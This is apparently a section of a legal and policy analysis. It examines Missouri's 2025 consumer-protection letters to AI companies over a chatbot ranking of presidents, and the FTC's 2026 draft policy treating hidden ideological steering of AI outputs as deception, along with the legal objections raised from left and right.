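Missouri's theory is strongest as a claim about how a company advertises its chatbot, whatever Trump's proper place in the ranking. Suppose a company advertises a chatbot as politically neutral but instructs its engineers to make Republican presidents look worse. Customers who paid for neutrality would not get it, even if a fair-minded historian agreed with the chatbot's ranking. The Missouri Attorney General's Office came closest to this version in its press release, which referred to AI content "falsely advertised as neutral fact".

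Such a case would be fairly easy to bring under the MMPA. The state would have to connect a misleading practice to the sale or advertisement of the chatbot, but it would not have to find a deceived customer. Under the Missouri Attorney General's rule on misrepresentation, *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 15 § 60-9.070*, the state does not need to prove, among other things, that the consumer relied on the claim or that the seller knew it was false. Private plaintiffs have a harder time because they face additional elements and limits, as *State Consumer Protection Law* explains.

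But Missouri would have to identify something misleading. The Missouri Attorney General's advertising rule bars sellers from making a "representation or statement of fact" that is false or could mislead buyers. A boast that a chatbot is "helpful" or "smart" would be too vague to test. A promise of accuracy is more specific, but an occasional error would not make it false, and ChatGPT, for one, carries a warning that it can make mistakes. A specific promise about method, such as "we do not train our model to favor a party", would help Missouri most, because internal records could prove it false.

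Lawson quoted no promise, but Missouri may not need one. The Missouri Revised Statutes also forbid "the concealment, suppression, or omission of any material fact", so a company that secretly tuned its chatbot against one party might break the law even if it never advertised neutrality. Missouri would need evidence of the tuning, and it would face the objection that a state cannot force a publisher to announce its political leanings.

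The other possibility is that the chatbot itself made the promise. *Garcia* offers some support here, in a part of the ruling that had nothing to do with the First Amendment. Conway let Garcia pursue a claim under Florida's consumer-protection law because she had alleged that the company promoted chatbots that told users they were real people, and others that bore labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". By the same logic, a chatbot that assured users it had no political bias might be making a claim on its maker's behalf. However, the Florida claim was about what the product was, which is a question of fact. Conway also required Garcia to identify the misleading statements and explain how they misled, which Lawson did not attempt. (He was asking for records, of course, not filing a lawsuit.)

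Missouri could also call a slanted chatbot an unfair practice, which requires no deception. But the Missouri Attorney General's Office itself says an unfair practice must cause or risk "substantial injury to consumers", and an unwelcome ranking of presidents does not obviously injure a reader.

### Which parts of the ranking are facts?

Lawson made the simpler argument that the ranking itself was false. The answers MRC collected and the objections to them mix several kinds of claim, which the table separates.

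| Claim | Can anyone check it? | What it would take to affect the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Trump moved the US embassy to Jerusalem | Yes, and it is true | A decision that policy toward Israel counts |
| Trump spoke of "very fine people on both sides" | Yes for the words, but people dispute what he meant by them | A decision that rhetoric counts, and a reading of the remark |
| Recorded antisemitic incidents rose between 2020 and 2024 | Yes, against the Anti-Defamation League's counts | A decision that presidents answer for what happens during their terms |
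| Trump's threat to Harvard's tax-exempt status was "overreach" | Yes for the threat, no for the label | A view on how far a president should go to punish a university |
| Trump ranks last of five | No | All of the above, and a way to weigh them |

Two people could agree on every checkable fact in the table and still rank the presidents differently, because one cares more about Israel and the other about the far right. Brown argues that no judge would find an objective answer to "best president" on any matter, since the answer depends on a person's values. Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek told Platformer that treating such a list as fraud was "so performatively ridiculous that calling a lawyer is almost a mistake".

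Calling a ranking an opinion doesn't always excuse it, though. If a chatbot ranked Trump last on the false ground that he had kept the embassy in Tel Aviv, a company that had advertised carefully checked facts might have to answer for the error. Lawson identified no error of this kind. He listed true facts in Trump's favor and treated the low ranking as proof that the chatbots had disregarded them, but the chatbots may have just given those facts less weight than he did.

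The letters therefore deserve Douek's ridicule, but it does not refute the stronger theory about a secretly tuned product. Brown addresses that theory and finds it "laughable" that companies would deliberately train chatbots against Trump and so undermine products on which they spend enormous sums. She is probably right that they would not crudely instruct a chatbot to disparage him. Commercial interest is less likely to prevent a subtler slant that the developers share and do not notice. But if nobody noticed the slant, it would be hard to argue that the company broke a promise about how it trains its model.

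### Why the Section 230 hint does not help

Missouri's press release correctly distinguished between hosting other people's posts and creating content when it raised the "safe harbor", but it was wrong to bring in neutrality.

Section 230 does not cover a chatbot's answer if a court treats it as the company's own content. If a court decides that the answer merely passes on what others wrote, Section 230 covers it, even if it is slanted. Neutrality does not affect immunity in either case, so it does not help Missouri. Brown notes that authorship is a trickier question for chatbots than for social networks.

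Losing immunity would not make the ranking illegal either. Section 230 is a defense, so without it a plaintiff would still have to show that the defendant broke some law, and no law forbids a company from ranking Trump last. Missouri also doesn't need to remove the defense to bring a real false-advertising case, because a company's advertisements are its own words, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

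Section 230 also creates a problem for both sides. The more firmly FIRE insists that a chatbot's answer is its developer's expression, the harder it is for the developer to claim that someone else provided it. To keep Section 230 out of the case, Missouri would say that the company created the answer, which helps the company argue that the answer is its own speech.

### FIRE's reliance on existing law

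FIRE advises legislators not to write special rules for AI, because existing law already covers many of the harms. Coleman (2026) gave Kentucky lawmakers this advice on FIRE's behalf in *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, naming fraud and consumer-protection laws among the tools they already had. His accompanying slides, *AI & the First Amendment* (2026), add "deceptive trade practices" to the list. Lukianoff and Thierer likewise want the authorities to "go after fraud as fraud". Bailey could reply that he did what FIRE recommends, because he had a general consumer statute, suspected deception, and asked for the evidence.

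FIRE argues that consumer-protection law exists to deal with things like "faulty toasters or false advertising", whereas Bailey used it against political speech. That distinction works well for the letters as Lawson wrote them. He objected to a conclusion about a politician and cited that politician's achievements as proof of deception. If this were enough, an attorney general could investigate any newspaper that calls its reporting accurate and then publishes an analysis he considers unfair.

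FIRE's distinction between false advertising and political speech works less well when the false advertisement is about political neutrality, because an investigator would have to examine a chatbot's political answers to find out whether its maker had lied about them. The slides for lawmakers do not resolve this. They state that AI outputs "receive First Amendment protection" and cite *Moody*, in which Barrett treated AI as an open question. Even if an answer is protected, that protection does not extend to a company's false claim about how it produced the answer.

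A better test is whether the state can prove its case without asking a judge to decide which political answer is right, including on Trump's record. Missouri could do this by producing an advertisement that promised equal treatment and an internal instruction to treat one party worse. It might also give a chatbot the same invented presidential record several times, changing only the party label, and see whether its rating changes.

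Lawson's first request, about any policy of disfavoring people because of their politics, could have been part of an investigation of that kind. In his fourth, he assumed that Trump's ranking needed explaining. He invoked a law against false advertising, but in none of the four requests did he ask Microsoft how it had advertised Copilot.

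## What became of the probe and its legal theory?

Missouri's probe has produced no public result. Bailey's office gave the four companies until about 8 August 2025 to answer. Bailey left a month later to become co-deputy director of the FBI, and Hanaway succeeded him as attorney general. FIRE later reported that Missouri had not sued. Digital Policy Alert's entry in its database of technology regulation, *Missouri Attorney General requested infomation from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists the letters as the only step and the status as "under deliberation".

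No reply from the companies, civil investigative demand over the rankings, closing notice or comment from Hanaway on the letters appears to be public. That doesn't prove that the probe ended. The companies could have replied in private, and an attorney general can let a request lapse without telling anyone. The office most likely let the matter drop when Bailey left, but Hanaway inherited his powers and could take it up again.

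### Did the letters change any answers?

FIRE's claim that the threat "no doubt" put pressure on OpenAI is conjecture, and FIRE does not say that the company gave in. The companies' silence is hard to interpret. Platformer pointed out that no AI lab leader had used the occasion to defend their company's right to free expression. It shared Douek's suspicion of quiet appeasement, noting that Meta had stopped fact-checking political speech, X had restored banned right-wing activists' accounts, and YouTube had stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election.

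These examples show that platforms' policies can move in the direction politicians want, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the Missouri letters. Conservatives had pressed the social networks for years, through public hearings as well as letters, and X restored many accounts because Elon Musk had bought the company and wanted them back.

Nobody seems to have shown that a chatbot's answer changed because of Missouri's probe. Showing this would require asking the same products the same questions many times before and after 9 July 2025, then ruling out routine model updates and changes in the news as causes. MRC's single answer from each chatbot is too little data for a baseline.

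Even a clear shift would be hard to attribute to Bailey, because other officials were also applying pressure. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan demanded records from 16 technology companies about whether the Biden administration had pushed them to censor AI products. Two weeks after the Missouri letters, Trump signed an order that barred federal agencies from buying AI models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". A company hoping to sell to the federal government had more reason to worry about that order than about Missouri's request.

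### Why has no court ruled?

The letters asked for voluntary answers, so there was no order for Missouri to enforce or for the companies to challenge. A company could still have sued over coercion or retaliation, but it would have struggled to show harm.

Media Matters was in a stronger position when it fought the fraud investigations that followed its reports about advertising on X. Bailey and Texas attorney general Ken Paxton had both formally demanded its records. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked both demands in 2024. In May 2025 an appeals court upheld the order against Paxton, finding that he had probably retaliated against Media Matters for its journalism. Media Matters could also describe a concrete injury, because its staff had held back stories for fear of the investigations, whereas OpenAI has reported nothing similar.

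The Supreme Court considered when such challenges can be brought in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers* (2026). New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed an anti-abortion pregnancy center for information including donors' identities. The state argued that the center had not yet been injured because only a court could force it to comply. The justices let the center bring its challenge in federal court. That ruling would help an AI company that received a civil investigative demand, but it would help less with a voluntary letter about training data, because the center's injury came from a formal demand that could deter its donors.

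Hanaway has since issued an investigative demand, citing the MMPA, to Mizzou Students for Justice in Palestine at the University of Missouri. *Lawsuit seeks end to Missouri attorney general's probe of pro-Palestine student group* (Jastrzebski, 2026) reported that lawyers from the Council on American-Islamic Relations announced a suit for the group on 20 November 2026. They want to end the investigation and call the demand a smokescreen.

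"Smokescreen" is the plaintiffs' word, and the case doesn't involve chatbots, but it shows that Bailey's successor is willing to use the same consumer statute to investigate a political group. It may also let a court decide how far the MMPA applies to political speech, a question the AI companies never took to court. A student group under investigation has more reason to sue than Google or Microsoft, since one ranking of presidents is a tiny part of their business.

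### A similar theory in Washington

On 1 July 2026, about a year after the Missouri letters, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, released a draft policy that also treats political slant in AI as consumer deception. It covers companies that distort their AI systems' outputs to serve undisclosed ideological goals. The FTC (2026) said it was acting on a December 2025 executive order in which Trump told it to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency did not mention Missouri in its announcement, and the similarity alone is not evidence that Bailey's letters inspired the draft.

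The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasons that AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to give users what they ask for as accurately as technology and resources allow. In its view, users therefore reasonably expect that nobody has steered the answers toward some other goal, and a company that secretly does so misleads them.

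The FTC gave the example of a developer who trains a model to distort its answer to a factual question in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". It excluded hallucinations, the false statements that models generate because of technical limits, unless a company has misrepresented how often they occur. The policy therefore covers intentional steering, and a wrong or unwelcome answer alone would not fall under it.

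The FTC's main example of a troublesome state law was Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, which Lukianoff had also attacked. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports the agency's warning that companies training chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses might violate Section 5. In the FTC's view, obeying a state law does not excuse deception, and federal law overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers.

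But a company could obey both laws by telling customers what it had done. Moriarty (2026) makes this point in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* to dispute the claim that federal law overrides Colorado's. Moriarty, who advised previous FTC chair Lina Khan, also notes that Colorado had already replaced the version of its law that Trump's order criticized.

Disclosure would also let a company avoid liability in general. The company could give its chatbot a political outlook as long as it told users clearly enough to change their expectations. A sentence in the terms of service might not be enough, and a single notice might not be either if later advertising gave the opposite impression. Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that the FTC left practical questions open, such as how often a company must repeat the notice and whether it would be enough to say that outputs comply with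 anti-discrimination law.

### How the FTC's theory differs from Bailey's

Moriarty distinguishes statements about AI models, which the FTC's legal analysis covers, from statements by the models, which it does not. The Missouri letters did not make this distinction. Under the FTC's analysis, a company may build a "woke" chatbot as long as it does not represent the product as something else. Lawson, by contrast, treated the chatbots' answers themselves as the deception. The FTC's approach would require the agency to show that OpenAI had deliberately steered the ranking and misled its users about doing so.

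Unlike Lawson, the FTC also tried to identify the promise that a company with slanted answers would be breaking. It said companies market their systems as distilling all of human knowledge to solve users' problems, and it inferred from this a promise that the answers would be free of hidden ideology.

That inference brings the FTC closer to Bailey's position than its legal analysis suggests. If merely selling a general-purpose chatbot implies political neutrality, every developer has promised it, whatever its advertisements say. Moriarty compares this with an argument the FTC rejected in *International Harvester*, where the agency's staff argued that a company implied its product was reasonably safe just by offering it for sale. The commissioners replied that they could not treat pure silence as deception without expanding the concept "virtually without limits". They did find the company's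 conduct unfair, because its product had injured people by spraying fuel, but the FTC makes no unfairness argument about chatbots.

The FTC was selective in its examples, much as Bailey was in his choice of recipients. CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias* reports more than half a dozen footnotes about Anthropic, many of them offered as examples of the bias the agency wants to stop. The draft doesn't mention Musk or xAI, and Grok appears only in a footnote quoting an advertisement that calls it "your truth-seeking AI companion".

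Yet Grok would be an obvious product to examine under the FTC's theory. According to CyberScoop, Musk has publicly admitted intervening when Grok's answers upset him, and those interventions have shaped what it writes on topics including South African race relations. xAI could argue that Musk's posts on X disclosed the steering, but if a line in the terms of service is too obscure, a post that most Grok users never saw probably is too.

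### Objections from left and right

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop. Groups that agree on little else objected that the agency would end up judging political speech.

On the left, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) argued that developers make editorial choices when they decide what a model may produce. Its best example is OpenAI's "model spec", published instructions for ChatGPT to avoid gore and answer factual questions from reliable sources. The ACLU compared these instructions to social media companies' moderation rules, which the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice*. The comparison is fairly strong because people wrote the instructions and anyone can read them. It is weaker for answers that no instruction covers, which may include the antisemitism ranking.

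The ACLU accepted limits on First Amendment protection for AI. It would let governments regulate software that screens job applicants or tenants, since discrimination in those decisions is conduct, not speech. It also argued that consumers may well expect AI products to obey civil-rights laws, and that if they do, a company that complies with Colorado's law is not deceiving them.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise regards shaping a model's outputs as a subjective editorial decision. It agrees with the FTC that laws like Colorado's interfere with what AI systems can tell people, but it objects to letting a federal agency interfere instead.

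Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) offered the most useful precedent in *Comments of TechFreedom*. In 2004 the advocacy group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. The agency's Republican chair, Timothy Muris, declined because he saw no way to evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself. The TechFreedom lawyers also quote old encyclopedia advertisements that promised impartiality far more explicitly than AI companies do. They conclude that the FTC cannot police claims of accuracy or objectivity without policing accuracy and objectivity themselves.

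That argument is persuasive for a slogan and for the implied promise on which the FTC mostly relies, but it goes too far as a general rule. The TechFreedom lawyers acknowledge that the FTC acted in 1967 against Rodale Press, which had advertised a health encyclopedia as containing the answer to any health problem. The agency judged the advertising, not the book's contents. An AI company's specific promise about how it trains its model would be the same kind of claim. The TechFreedom lawyers would reply that Rodale's claims concerned health and were easy to disprove, and that the government has no legitimate interest in balancing political views.

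The conservative Washington Legal Foundation objects to a more basic premise, that officials can reliably separate fact from opinion. The foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, Zac Morgan, as saying that the Constitution forbids the FTC to act as the "Federal Truth Commission".

The foundation, the ACLU and TechFreedom all reject disclosure as a solution because they think it would force companies to speak. The ACLU cites a federal appeals court ruling against a California law that required platforms to state their policy views on divisive subjects. Arnold & Porter's lawyers expect the FTC to answer that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgment.

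Whether a duty to disclose looks like compelled speech depends largely on whether the company actually claimed to be neutral. If it advertised neutrality, it can correct the advertisement or stop running it, so it still has a choice. If the FTC infers the claim from the sale of any chatbot, the company can comply only by publishing a description of its own politics that the agency finds adequate, which looks much more like compelled speech.

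FTC chair Andrew Ferguson once had similar doubts. He dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, writing that its use of Section 5 conflicted with the First Amendment. Moriarty finds that hard to reconcile with the new draft, though he concedes that the complaint is not public and that Ferguson may have had a good reason.

America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, urged the FTC to adopt the policy in full. It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic present liberal values as neutral truth, and that a reasonable consumer would not expect this from a product sold as useful and reliable. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of R Street questioned the argument about consumer expectations in their own comment. Thierer is Lukianoff's co-author. They noted that most language models already carry disclosures about their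 outputs, which would make it hard to prove that anyone was deceived. CyberScoop's article does not quote FIRE, but it covers only a small share of the comments.

EFF asked the FTC to withdraw its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and the International Center for Law & Economics asked for substantial revisions, including a clearer account of which practices would break the law. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed. A final version would show companies how the FTC interprets Section 5, but the agency would still have to prove deception against a particular company.
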